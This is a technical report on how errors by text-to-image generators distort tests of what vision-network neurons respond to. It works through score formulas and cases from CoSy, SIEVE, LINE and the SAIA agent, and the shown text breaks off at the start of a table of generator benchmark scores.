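# Text-to-image errors as confounds in tests of neuron descriptions

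## How generated images are used to test what a neuron responds to

A vision model is a neural network that takes in an image and passes it through many layers of intermediate numbers to produce an output, often a class label such as "submarine". Interpretability researchers try to find out what those numbers represent. They often study one component at a time, using a method that selects a component and gives it a short description, such as "curly dense coat". The description may be wrong, so it needs testing. A common test since 2024 is to generate images from the description with a text-to-image model and record whether the component responds to them. The test is only as reliable as the match between the images and the description, and text-to-image models sometimes generate something else.

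### Units and their descriptions

A unit is one component of a vision network whose response to an image is a single number, the unit's activation. Researchers also call it a neuron, and this report uses both terms. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) define units broadly to include single neurons, channels of a convolutional network, weighted combinations of neurons, and features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split a layer's activity into separate parts. Output units are in the last layer, and training ties each one to a named class, so researchers know what it should respond to. Hidden units are in earlier layers and have no names.

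A description is a word or phrase meant to identify what makes a unit respond. Oikarinen and colleagues treat it as a human-understandable approximation of the function that maps an image to the unit's activation. An accurate description therefore requires that the unit respond strongly to images that fit it and little or not at all to images that don't. "Dog" is a poor description of a unit that responds to all pets, even though every picture of a dog activates the unit.

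### Why testers generate images instead of looking for them

Network Dissection, the 2017 method that started this line of work, compared units with a collection of images in which every pixel was labelled with an object or attribute. A tester could use the labels to check a description, but only if the collection contained the word. Later methods do not restrict descriptions to a fixed list. MILAN, for instance, learned from people's descriptions of image regions and can produce any phrase. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes the description "bristles of various colors", for which nobody keeps a labelled set of photographs. A text-to-image model, or generator, produces a set of images from the phrase alone.

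Generated images are also useful because they are new. Most methods derive a description from the dataset images that activate a unit most strongly, so a description that fits only those images would still score well if it were tested on them. Ji and colleagues value the generator for this reason, though they concede that its own training data may influence the images it produces.

Some researchers use photographs from the web instead of generated images. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) describes a procedure that confirms a label if at least 80% of the photographs retrieved for it activate the unit above a threshold and the activations for those photographs are significantly stronger in a statistical test. Using real photographs avoids errors made by an image generator, but it limits the tester to things that other people have photographed and captioned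 in roughly the same words as the label.

### The CoSy procedure

*CoSy* (Concept Synthesis; Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a benchmark that other groups now use. For a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes, the benchmark works as follows.

1. The tester puts the description into a template, "realistic photo of a close up of", followed by the phrase.
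2. The generator, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), makes 50 images from that prompt.
3. The tester takes a set of control images, natural photographs of many subjects. For an ImageNet network these are the ImageNet validation photographs.
4. The network processes both sets, and the tester records the unit's activation for each image. A convolutional unit gives a grid of values, one per image region, which the tester averages: a grid of 0, 0, 0 and 8 becomes 2.
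5. A formula compares the activations on the generated images with those on the controls.

Kopf and colleagues chose the template by comparing five. They generated images for 50 ImageNet classes with each template and used CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared numerical space, to measure how closely the images resembled real photographs of the same class. With SDXL, the close-up template reached an average similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for "a painting of". For networks that recognise scenes, the plainer "photo of" did best, so the team used that instead.

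CoSy has two scores. Suppose that three control images give activations of 0, 1 and 2, and that four generated images give 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the share of control–generated pairs in which the generated image wins:

AUC = (number of pairs in which the generated image has the higher activation) / (number of controls × number of generated images)

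Of the 12 pairs here, the generated image loses only one, 1.5 against 2, so the AUC is 11/12, or 0.92. Chance is 0.5 and the maximum is 1. The mean activation difference (MAD) measures how far apart the two groups lie:

MAD = (mean of generated − mean of controls) / (standard deviation of controls)

The neuron's activation averages 3 on the generated images and 1 on the controls, where the standard deviation is 1, so the MAD is 2. The MAD has no upper limit, and a few very high activations can raise it, whereas the AUC depends only on how the activations rank.

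Ji and colleagues use a stricter score, the activation rate, in their method SIEVE. They set a threshold T for each unit so that only the top 1% of its activations on natural images exceed it, and then count:

activation rate = (number of generated images with activation above T) / (number of generated images)

If T is 4 in the example, one image in four passes and the rate is 0.25. The same four images give an excellent AUC but a poor activation rate, so how much a drawing error affects the result depends partly on which score is used. SIEVE discards descriptions whose rate is below the initial mean, then recomputes the mean over the rest. For a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network), the final mean is 86.29%, compared with 72.87% without this verification step. Some of that gain is automatic, because removing low values raises an average. SIEVE would also discard a true description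 if the generator drew it badly.

AUC, MAD and the activation rate would all have weaknesses even if the generated images were perfect. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether a metric's score drops when they make a correct concept too narrow, by randomly deleting half of its labels, or too broad, by adding incorrect labels. Neither AUC nor MAD passed both tests, and they advise against relying on either alone. The activation rate has the same form as what they call precision, the probability that a unit is active given that the concept is present. Precision favours narrow descriptions, so "dog" gets a perfect score for a unit that responds to all pets.

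### The check with true and random labels

Kopf and colleagues tested whether CoSy can tell a right description from a wrong one on output units, which have a known correct description. In four ImageNet networks, they scored the unit for each of 50 classes twice, once with its true class name and once with a randomly chosen one.

| Network | AUC, true label | AUC, random label | MAD, true label | MAD, random label |
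|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

The separation is nearly perfect, and it held when the team removed the unit's own class from the control photographs. The team also found that output units responded to generated and natural images of their class in largely overlapping ranges, with slightly stronger responses to the generated ones. Restarting the generator from ten random seeds for six classes hardly changed the AUC, and even the least stable class, "beer bottle", averaged 0.99.

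This is good evidence that SDXL can draw common objects such as beer bottles. ImageNet class names are mostly nouns for objects with a definite look, such as "coffee mug" and "submarine", but descriptions of hidden units often don't name such objects. MILAN produced phrases like "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing". In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet50, its descriptions averaged an AUC of 0.44, below chance, while two competing methods, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, reached 0.95 and 0.96. Kopf and colleagues think the generator's trouble with abstract phrases probably contributed a good deal to MILAN's low scores. The exact contribution is unknown, because the check with class names can't show whether a low score comes from a bad description or from bad images of a good one.

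They also defend the method by arguing that a good description should be understandable to people anyway, so a phrase the generator can't depict may deserve a low score. That seems fair for "nothing" but less convincing for "white areas", which a person could use fairly easily to sort photographs.

The wrong labels in the check were also easy to reject. They were class names drawn at random, which usually have no connection with the unit, whereas the mistakes that labelling methods make tend to be close to the truth. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend et al., 2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cartons but gets the label "cat", because cats often sit in cartons in the photographs. A test that rejects "submarine" for this unit may still accept "cat".

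### Which generators are in use

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still rely on the method, many of them with generators that were no longer new. SDXL came out in 2023, and FLUX.1-dev, an open model from Black Forest Labs, in 2024. Ji and colleagues name Stable Diffusion as their generator and cite the SDXL paper for it. Bouanani and colleagues score labels in two ways. One is AUC, which CoSy also uses. The other is the unit's mean activation on images from a diffusion model (the family SDXL belongs to), divided by the unit's highest activation in the dataset. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) also uses SDXL by default, because it needs less memory and runs faster than FLUX.1-dev.

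Automated agents also use generators. In these systems, a language model designs its own experiments on a unit and can request new images or edits of existing ones. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) lists both tools. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave their agent a version of FLUX.1-dev, compressed to save memory, for new images and FLUX.1-Kontext-dev for edits.

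In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used a newer generator, Google's Imagen 4.0, to apply the same kind of test to "digital twins", networks that predict how recorded neurons in a macaque's visual cortex respond to images. For 96.1% of 205 neurons in the area called V4, the best generated image, shifted, scaled and rotated to suit the neuron, drove the predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural photographs. Random photographs with the same adjustments did so for 8.8%. The criterion is lenient because it counts only the best image, so one good image is enough even if several others are bad. Lad and colleagues also report that the images sometimes missed part of a neuron's behaviour. For example, one neuron responded to eye-like shapes on backgrounds of any colour, but the generated images did not fully reflect that range.

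Testers still use older generators for practical reasons. A tester may need 50 images for each of thousands of descriptions, which favours models that need little compute, and Kopf and colleagues used only open models that anyone can download. SDXL's drawing errors therefore still affect results published in 2026.

### From description to activation

To test whether a description fits a neuron, the tester turns the description into a prompt, generates images from it, and measures how strongly the neuron activates on them. Using the resulting score to judge the description assumes that each intermediate step worked, above all that the images show what the prompt describes.

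Prompt adherence is the degree to which a generated image shows what its prompt describes and nothing that conflicts with it. Poor adherence is a confound, a factor other than the one being tested that also changes the result, so we can't tell from the result alone which factor caused it.

Ji and colleagues' method proposed two descriptions for unit 162 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18. Images of "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98, and images of "small round beards" had a rate of 0.26. They take the low rate as a sign that the beard description may be incorrect, and that may well be right. But "small round beards" is an unusual prompt. If the generator drew long beards, or faces with no beard, a unit that does respond to small round beards could also have scored 0.26. A wrong description could also score high if the pictures contain something else that the unit responds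 to. Detecting either error requires a person, another model or an agent that looks at its own images to check the pictures, because the score alone doesn't reveal it.

Four kinds of drawing error can confound these tests. The generator may leave out a requested concept, draw it as something else, or make it unrecognisable. It may put a requested property on the wrong object, so that "a red car and a green bench" yields a green car. It may add context that isn't in the prompt, such as water behind a boat. Finally, it may repeatedly draw the same narrow, typical version of a concept when the prompt leaves the details open.

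## How a drawing error changes the score

All of these errors affect the score in the same way. If a tester makes 50 images from a description and only 40 show the concept correctly, the other 10 still go through the network, and their activations count as much as the rest. The rendering rate, q, is the share of images that show the concept correctly, here 0.8. A tester who knew q and how the unit responds to the failed images could use simple arithmetic to calculate how much the errors changed the score.

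### One formula for three scores

AUC, MAD and the activation rate are all averages over the generated images. For the AUC, take each generated image in turn and find the share of control images that it beats. An image that activates the unit more than 90% of the controls do contributes 0.9, and the AUC is the mean of these contributions. The mean of a mixed group is the mean of its parts, each weighted by its share, so

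AUC observed = q × AUC(shown) + (1 − q) × AUC(not shown)

AUC(shown) is the score from the images that show the concept, and AUC(not shown) is the score from the failures.

The MAD has the same form because the failures change only one term in it, the mean of the generated activations. The mean and standard deviation of the controls come from other photographs, so the failures don't affect them. For the activation rate, each image contributes 1 if it passes the unit's threshold and 0 if it doesn't, so the same weighting applies.

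Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, proved a version of the AUC formula for a different purpose, training classifiers on examples with wrong labels. In their setting the mislabelled examples come from the opposite class. Here that would mean that failed images activate the unit just as random control images do. AUC(not shown) is then 0.5, and the formula becomes

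AUC observed = q × AUC(shown) + (1 − q)/2

Their theorem also covers errors in the control group. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that a test with generated images labels each image by its prompt and treats every control photograph as a negative, although some of those photographs may contain the concept. If a share c of them does, the AUC's distance from chance shrinks to (q − c) times what it would be with correct labels. For an ImageNet class, c is about 0.001, which makes no practical difference, but for "white areas" it could be large enough to matter.

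Charoenphakdee and colleagues were interested in the formula because label errors of this kind shrink every classifier's distance from chance by the same factor, so they don't change which classifier is best. Similarly, if a tester shows one set of images to many units, drawing errors don't change which unit scores best. But testers usually compare several descriptions of one unit, and each description has its own images and its own q. Drawing errors then lower the scores of the hardest-to-draw descriptions the most.

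### How a true description loses to a rough one

This illustrative example uses the AUC and MAD scores that Kopf and colleagues obtained for ResNet18. The scores for true class names represent correctly drawn images, and the scores for random names represent failures that show something unrelated. The assumed activation rate is 0.98 for correct images and 0.01 for failures, the latter because 1% of natural photographs pass the threshold by definition.

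| Rendering rate q | AUC | MAD | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 6.46 | 0.98 |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 4.82 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 3.18 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.53 | 0.25 |
| 0.00 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.01 |

Now suppose that a rival description is only roughly right but names something easy to draw, so that its images always come out well and score 0.85. With perfect drawing, the true description wins by 0.13. The two are level when

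q = (0.85 − 0.47) / (0.98 − 0.47) ≈ 0.75

With 50 images, the true description is still ahead after 12 failures and behind after 13.

Differences between methods in published comparisons are often much smaller. In this example, each failed image in a set of 50 lowers the AUC by about 0.01, which is the whole gap between INVERT and CLIP-Dissect in the ResNet50 benchmark described earlier. The gap could arise if one method's descriptions produced, on average, one more failed image per set than the other's.

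A rival description that is too narrow can outscore the true one after even fewer drawing errors, because AUC and MAD often fail to penalise narrowness. When Oikarinen and colleagues deleted half of a correct concept's labels, AUC as CoSy computes it fell noticeably for only 52.81% of neurons, and MAD for 59.81%. For the unit that responds to all pets, one or two bad drawings of "pet" could therefore give "dog" the higher score.

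One test for overly broad descriptions doubles the number of positive examples by adding random inputs. This lowered the AUC for 99.99% of neurons and the MAD for 99.34%, as it should if a description is too broad. But a correct description produces roughly the same mix of positives when only half the generated images show the described concept (q = 0.5). The score therefore also falls when the generator draws badly, and the tester can't tell from the drop which problem caused it.

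### False rejection and false acceptance

In the examples so far, the failed images lacked what the unit responds to, so a true description scored too low. Discarding the description because of that score is a false rejection. This error can occur in SIEVE because its cut-off is the initial mean activation rate, which Ji and colleagues measured as 72.87% for ResNet-50. With that cut-off, the true description in the table would fail if q dropped below about 0.74. If the generator drew everything worse, the cut-off would also fall, so the descriptions most at risk are those it draws worse than the others.

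False acceptance, keeping a false description, can happen when the images contain something that nobody requested, such as water behind a boat, and the unit responds to that. Every image may show the requested concept, so q may be 1. The relevant share is now r, the proportion of images that contain the extra content:

AUC observed = r × AUC(with extra content) + (1 − r) × AUC(without it)

The unit from the previous section responds to cartons but has the label "cat". If the generator put a carton in 30 of its 50 pictures of cats, the wrong label would score 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.47 = 0.78, using the same illustrative figures. A tester who checked only whether each picture contained a cat would find nothing wrong.

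Drawing errors usually distort the score less when the description is false, because the score would be low anyway. The exception is when the generator mistakenly draws something the unit responds to, which raises the score. For example, the false description "cat" could score well for a unit that responds to cartons if the generator drew an empty carton instead of a cat.

### Why more images do not remove the error

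A larger set of images reduces random error, but failed images still bias the score downward. At q = 0.5, a set of 50 won't always contain exactly 25 good images. The number varies with a standard deviation of about 3.5, which alone moves the AUC in the example by about 0.04. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so with 5,000 images the variation would be about 0.004. The score would then settle at 0.73 rather than approach 0.98, because the larger set has the same share of failures.

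Changing the generator's random seed has the same limitation. In the ten-seed test by Kopf and colleagues, the AUC had a standard deviation of only 0.0007, which is evidence that the scores are consistent. But scores would be just as consistent if the generator made the same mistake in every picture.

Averaging over many units doesn't correct for drawing errors if one labelling method tends to produce phrases that are hard to draw. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet18, MILAN's descriptions averaged an AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.93 for both CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. Poor descriptions could explain MILAN's lower score, but so could true descriptions with a rendering rate of about 0.27, if the figures from the worked example applied to hidden units. Both extremes are unlikely, but the average alone can't rule out either.

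To reduce the bias, the tester has to raise q or estimate it. Kopf and colleagues note that a generator may do badly on concepts missing from its training data, and they suggest examining that data, assessing the generator's performance, or trying a more specialised model. Estimating q usually means having another model inspect the images, and that model also makes errors.

### Neuron 162

Both of the descriptions that Ji and colleagues tested for neuron 162 came from images that activate it strongly, so neither "curly dense coat", with its rate of 0.98, nor "small round beards", with 0.26, was an arbitrary guess. If failed images pass the threshold as rarely as ordinary photographs do, the formula for the beard description is

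0.26 = q × rate(shown) + (1 − q) × 0.01

This equation has two unknowns, so the rate on correct images could be anything from 0.26 to 1. If the generator drew every beard correctly, the rate is 0.26 and the description is poor. If it drew half of them correctly, the rate is 0.51. If it drew only about 26% correctly, the rate is 0.98, as good as the rate for the coat.

The concept's wording gives some reason to suspect errors in the drawings. In the caption that reports the result, Ji and colleagues also call the concept "small round whiskers". A generator could plausibly draw a man's beard, a dog's muzzle or a cat's whiskers for either phrase, and the neuron may respond to only one of these. SIEVE sends the generated images straight to the network, so it would not detect a wrong drawing. A person could probably check by looking through the images for a few minutes.

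The curly coat's score of 0.98 is less ambiguous. Nearly every image passed the threshold, so the images must contain something that strongly activates the neuron. That may be the curly coat or another feature of the animals that have it.

The same ambiguity can affect a whole network. Ji and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images from EuroSAT. SIEVE's mean activation rate was 75.45%, compared with 84.40% for a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of places. CLIP-Dissect's rates were 43.16% and 56.90%. The generated images differed from the satellite images in perspective and texture, and Ji and colleagues think this mismatch affected both the descriptions and their verification. Whether an image shows a concept "correctly" therefore depends partly on the network's training. For example, a good image of a forest seen from the ground may not test a unit that has learned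 to recognise forests from above.

Lad and colleagues found a similar result with their digital twins of macaque neurons. They also wrote descriptions of what suppresses each neuron and tested whether images made from them pushed the predicted response below the 5th percentile for natural photographs. This worked for 97.6% of neurons in V4, but for only 56% in V1, an earlier visual area that responds to simpler features such as edges. They tentatively suggest that such features may be hard to put into words, but a generator that can't draw fine patterns precisely would produce the same shortfall.

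### Experiments with deliberate errors

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues studied the effect of generator errors by deliberately introducing them into a test whose right answer was already known. Their agent, SAIA, looks for visual attributes that a model depends on, such as flowers for a vase classifier. It uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its language model and can generate images, edit them, and look up the real photographs that get the highest scores.

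Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes ten prompts for images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten for images that should score low. A generator draws the images and the model under study scores them. If the two groups' scores don't differ enough, SAIA reviews the results and starts another round. It can do up to ten rounds, though most runs end after two to four.

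To evaluate the agent, the team built 130 models with known dependences. These are object detectors, not hidden units, but each outputs one number per image, so the same problem arises. One detects ties but gives its full score only when a man is present.

In the experiment on random failures, the team replaced SAIA's prompt with an empty string in 50% of its calls to the generator, which then produced unrelated images. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials, either while testing hypotheses or while reviewing its conclusion, and then changed its approach or ignored the bad images. This detection rate doesn't measure how often SAIA reached the right answer. The errors were also easy to spot, since an unrelated image is much more conspicuous than a long beard generated from a prompt for a small round one.

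The other experiment introduced a systematic bias into tests of the tie detector. Whenever SAIA's prompt contained "a person", the team changed it to "a man" 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the time, depending on the setting, and to "a woman" the rest of the time. SAIA found the detector's dependence on men at all five settings, but it needed more rounds when the generator's bias towards men matched the detector's. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with the unaltered generator, which almost always drew a man for the prompt "a person wearing a tie".

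The delay makes sense because when every picture contains a man, the detector always gives its full score and nothing in the results suggests that the man matters. A low score for a clearly visible tie on a woman would be a clue. The substitution applied only to the phrase "a person", so SAIA could still find out by asking for a woman explicitly, which may be why it succeeded even at 100% men. The experiment covers one detector and one attribute, and a generator that drew men even when asked for women would be a harder test.

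### Why an agent can recover when a single score cannot

When the generator didn't follow a prompt, SAIA's agent usually either edited a real photograph that the model had scored highly or left out the failed images. Editing a photograph spares the generator from drawing the whole scene from words, and leaving out failed images raises q for the rest. A low score in SAIA also leads to another round of tests, while in SIEVE it removes the description.

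A single-pass test has no later round in which to correct a drawing error. Lad and colleagues, for example, write one description per neuron and do not refine it against the neuron's responses. That makes their results easier to interpret in one respect, because they don't adjust the description to fit the test images. But if the generator's images don't show what the description means, the score records only a weak response.

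Iteration also carries a risk. Because SAIA receives the images and their scores together, it could dismiss an image as badly drawn when the image actually contradicts its hypothesis. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's prior beliefs may lead to confirmation bias, and that the method depends on the quality of the generated images, especially for rare concepts. It would be safer to decide which images to exclude before any person or model sees the activations.

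As a further check, the team collected real photographs with and without the relevant attribute for five dependences that SAIA had found in two widely used models, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8. The scores differed in the expected direction in all five cases, but the size of the difference was often not the same as in generated images. For wine glasses in CLIP, the average scores were 0.27 with the attribute and 0.21 without it in generated images, but 0.21 and 0.20 in real ones. For pedestrians in YOLOv8, which SAIA had found to depend on crosswalks, the averages were 0.54 and 0.33 in generated images, but 0.49 and 0.07 in real ones. The generator may have added street features to pictures that were supposed to lack them, or it may have drawn pedestrians larger and more clearly than they appear in the photographs.

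## Concepts that are left out or drawn wrongly

An omission is a requested concept that is missing from the image. For example, the prompt mentions a bird feeder and the generator draws an empty garden. In a misrendering, the generator attempts the concept but draws something else or something unrecognisable, such as a string and a hook with no feeder. Both errors usually lead to a false rejection, but a misrendered image may still contain part of what the unit responds to, so a true description can look only partly right.

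### Rare concepts

A text-to-image model learns to draw concepts from captioned images, so it has little to learn from when few images show a concept. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such gaps across 32,000 visual concepts. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a web collection used to train many open generators. Four generators (Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky) drew an image from each caption, which paired each generated image with a real one for the same caption.

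To find out which concepts each image contained, the team ran it through DINOv2, a vision model that learned from unlabelled images, and then through a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features. Each feature stands for one concept. Nobody chose the concepts in advance, and the team named the ones it discusses by looking at the images that activated them most. For each concept k, the comparison is

δ(k) = σ(mean activation in generated images − mean activation in real images)

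where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any difference into a number between 0 and 1. A δ of 0.5 means that the concept is equally strong in both sets. If it averages 3.0 in the real images and 0.5 in the generated ones, δ is σ(−2.5), or about 0.08. The team calls a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9.

All four generators suppressed concepts more than they exaggerated them. The skewness of δ, which is negative when the longer tail is on the suppressed side, ranged from −0.23 for Kandinsky to −0.54 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Concepts that were rare in the real images tended to have the largest discrepancies.

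The generators shared only some of their gaps. The δ values of the two Stable Diffusion versions had a correlation of 0.82, but those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. Only Kandinsky left out pans, but all four generators failed to draw "solid white on documents", even when the caption mentioned it. Switching generators in a neuron test would therefore keep some true descriptions from being rejected, but not others.

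A low δ can result from an incomplete caption as well as from a generator's error. Web captions rarely mention everything in a photograph, and a generator that leaves out an unmentioned wooden table is still following the prompt. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that vague captions explain some of the differences. Their stress test avoids this problem by naming the concept in every prompt. They had ChatGPT-4o write 50 prompts that highlighted a suppressed concept, generated five images from each, ranked the 250 images by the strength of the concept's feature, and reviewed all of them by eye.

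Kandinsky generally failed to draw a bird feeder, though it sometimes drew a holder or a string, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 could draw one. Kandinsky could draw a glossy DVD disc, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 sometimes drew only a round hole. The team doesn't report success counts, so the test can't be used to estimate q, but it does show that a generator can fail on an ordinary object across dozens of differently worded prompts. Rewording the description would not have stopped a tester who used Kandinsky from rejecting a correct "bird feeder" label.

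The four generators date from 2022 and 2023, and later training can narrow such gaps. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained further on human preferences produced images whose concepts were closer to those in the real images.

### Abstract and low-level phrases

The phrase "white areas" names a property without saying what has it, so the generator must add an object or a scene, and the white area may end up small or missing. White areas appear in many photographs, so rarity can't explain the trouble with this phrase.

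MILAN, which produced this phrase, had an average AUC of at most 0.65 on each of the six networks in the CoSy benchmark. Bad drawings may explain part of that, but Kopf and colleagues also found evidence against the descriptions themselves. All the methods they compared scored worse in the lower layers of ResNet18, where units respond to simple features such as colours and textures. For several units that detected simple patterns, the methods proposed more complex concepts, which would deserve a low score even if the generator drew them perfectly.

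For "white areas", a tester could separate the two explanations without a generator by using a short program to measure how much of each control photograph is white, then checking whether the unit's activation rises with that amount.

*LINE*, the method by Zaigrajew and colleagues, provides a more detailed example. It searches for a description in rounds. A language model proposes a phrase, SDXL draws five images of it, and the unit's mean activation on those images becomes the phrase's score. The language model sees the scores so far before it makes its next proposal. For unit 1255 in a ResNet50 trained on photographs of places, the search produced these scores, among others:

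| Phrase | Mean activation |
|---|---|
| weightlifting | 1.46 |
| pool table | 0.88 |
| dumbbell | 0.72 |
| weight bar | 0.64 |
| barbell | 0.62 |
| weighted axis | 0.16 |
| bar | 0.10 |

Zaigrajew and colleagues give "weighted axis" as an example of a concept that the generator failed to draw. The language model proposed it because dumbbells and barbells both have a central axis with weights attached. Pictures of dumbbells therefore show that concept, and they scored more than four times as high as "weighted axis" did. The low score for "bar" may have a similar cause, since "a realistic photo of a bar" could easily produce a picture of a place that serves drinks.

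In an iterative search, a bad drawing also affects later proposals. LINE instructs the language model not to propose the same phrase twice, so a badly drawn phrase is not tested again, and its low score discourages similar ideas. Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that this can skew the final description, but they note that such failures are easy to spot because LINE keeps the images. For unit 1255, the failure probably did little harm because the search had already found "weightlifting", which was easier to draw and scored much higher.

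### Style words

LINE adds a random camera angle and type of lighting to each prompt to vary the images. A prompt might be "A realistic photo of a weighted axis, aerial view, cinematic lighting". Zaigrajew and colleagues found that these additions often overshadowed very abstract concepts, probably because "aerial view" and "cinematic lighting" describe familiar kinds of photograph, while "weighted axis" has no settled appearance.

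The added words therefore interfere most with descriptions that are already hard to draw. The words also vary between images, and with only five images per phrase, one or two that show mostly lighting can change the mean response a lot. A tester can check for this by generating a second set of images from the phrase alone. A much stronger response to that set would suggest that the style words were displacing the concept.

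### Objects that disappear from a longer prompt

A generator that can draw a car and a book separately may still leave one out when the prompt mentions both. In 2023 Chefer and colleagues called this "catastrophic neglect" in *Attend-and-Excite*, a paper on Stable Diffusion. They traced this to cross-attention, the mechanism that passes information from the words to the image.

Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the model gives every word in the prompt a weight for each region of the image. These weights determine how much each word influences the region, and they add up to 1, so more weight for one word leaves less for the others. If "car" gets high weights everywhere and "book" gets a high weight nowhere, no region develops into a book. At each step, Attend-and-Excite finds the most neglected object word and adjusts the unfinished image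 so that the word gets more weight in at least one region.

SDXL also uses cross-attention, in which information flows only from the text to the image. FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 place words and image regions in a single sequence where each can influence the other. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, found that the newer design still leaves out objects. They also found that a simple classifier could use the internal representation of an object's word in the middle layers of FLUX.1-dev to predict, with up to 91.0% accuracy, whether the finished image would contain that object.

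The team then used the difference between the "missing" and "present" representations to correct the generator. When they pushed a word's representation towards "missing" during the early steps, the generator drew the object more often. The table gives the share of successful images by number of requested objects.

| Generator | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
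| FLUX.1-dev, corrected | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

Each object is also less likely to appear when a prompt includes more of them. With two objects, uncorrected FLUX.1-dev draws both in 81% of images, as it would if each had an independent 90% chance of appearing. At that rate, six objects would all appear in 53% of images, but they do so in only 18%.

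Most neuron descriptions name one thing, so this kind of omission mainly affects compound descriptions. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried a version of LINE that joins a unit's three best phrases with "and", and it scored consistently higher than the single-phrase version, even though generators often drop objects. Each of the three phrases had already activated the unit by itself, so an image showing only one or two of them could still get a strong response. Omission does more harm when the unit needs the whole combination, as with the detector described earlier, which gives a tie its full score only when a man is present.

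### Satellite images

A concept can also be common in general but unfamiliar in the form a particular network has learned, as in Ji and colleagues' test on a network trained on EuroSAT satellite images. SIEVE's mean activation rate was 9 percentage points lower on that network than on one trained on Places365, which contains ordinary photographs of places. Worse descriptions and unsuitable test images could both have contributed.

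Results for two older methods confirm that the descriptions themselves got worse. For output units, the team measured how similar each description was to the true class name. The average similarity fell from 0.79 on Places365 to 0.72 on EuroSAT for CLIP-Dissect, and from 0.75 to 0.70 for WWW. Neither method uses generated images, so bad drawings can't explain these drops. Activation rates also fell, by 14 percentage points for CLIP-Dissect and 9 for WWW, but both worse descriptions and unsuitable images contributed, and the data don't show how much of the fall each caused.

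SIEVE's 9-point fall may understate the damage. The rate covers only descriptions that pass verification, so a true description that failed because the generator drew a ground-level view would be left out of the average. Adding "satellite image of" to the prompt might help if the generator can draw convincing satellite images.

### Does a description that can't be drawn deserve a low score?

Kopf and colleagues argue that a good description should be understandable to people anyway, but they assume that generators and people have trouble with the same phrases. One way to check is to ask whether several people would sort a pile of photographs the same way when given the phrase.

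The argument holds for vague phrases such as "similar patterns", because people would probably disagree about which photographs fit. "Weighted axis" is also vague, because a reader who hasn't seen the language model's reasoning might think of a chart or a wheel. A low score is reasonable for such phrases, but it is weak evidence that the underlying idea was wrong.

The argument fails when a phrase is clear but the generator can't draw it. For example, anyone can pick out a document with a solid white background or a picture of a bird feeder, even if the generator can't draw one. Precise textures can have the same problem. People could easily sort fabrics by whether the stripes are two or five millimetres apart, but a generator may not control the spacing.

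Specialist terms are a harder case because only some people understand them. Radiologists call a hazy patch on a lung scan a "ground-glass opacity", and that term would be an excellent description of a unit that detects such patches. Zaigrajew and colleagues say medical imaging may lack sufficiently accurate generators, though they didn't test this. If they are right, a test with generated images could favour "grey blur" over the term a doctor would find more useful.

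Rare species raise a similar problem, but an unfamiliar name alone doesn't cause it. Kopf and colleagues' ten-seed test included the bulbul, a songbird that many people couldn't identify. SDXL's bulbul images had an average AUC of 0.9996 for the bulbul unit. The controls contained no bulbuls but many other kinds of bird, and the generated images activated the unit more strongly than nearly all of these birds did, so SDXL must have drawn more than a generic songbird. Bohacek and colleagues found a link between rarity and error, so species with far fewer photographs online are more likely to be drawn wrongly.

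A misdrawn species can also cause a false acceptance. Suppose a unit responds to a common finch but its description names a rare one. If the generator draws the common finch for both names, the wrong description gets a high score. The defence that unclear phrases deserve low scores does not apply here, because the score is too high.

### Failure rates of older and newer generators

The most widely reported figures are scores on *GenEval* (2023), a benchmark that uses an object detector to look for the requested objects in each image. The table shows the share of images that passed for prompts with one object and for prompts with two. The figures for Z-Image-Turbo come from *Semantic Detour Flow* (2026) and the rest from *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026).

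| Generator | Released | One object | Two objects |
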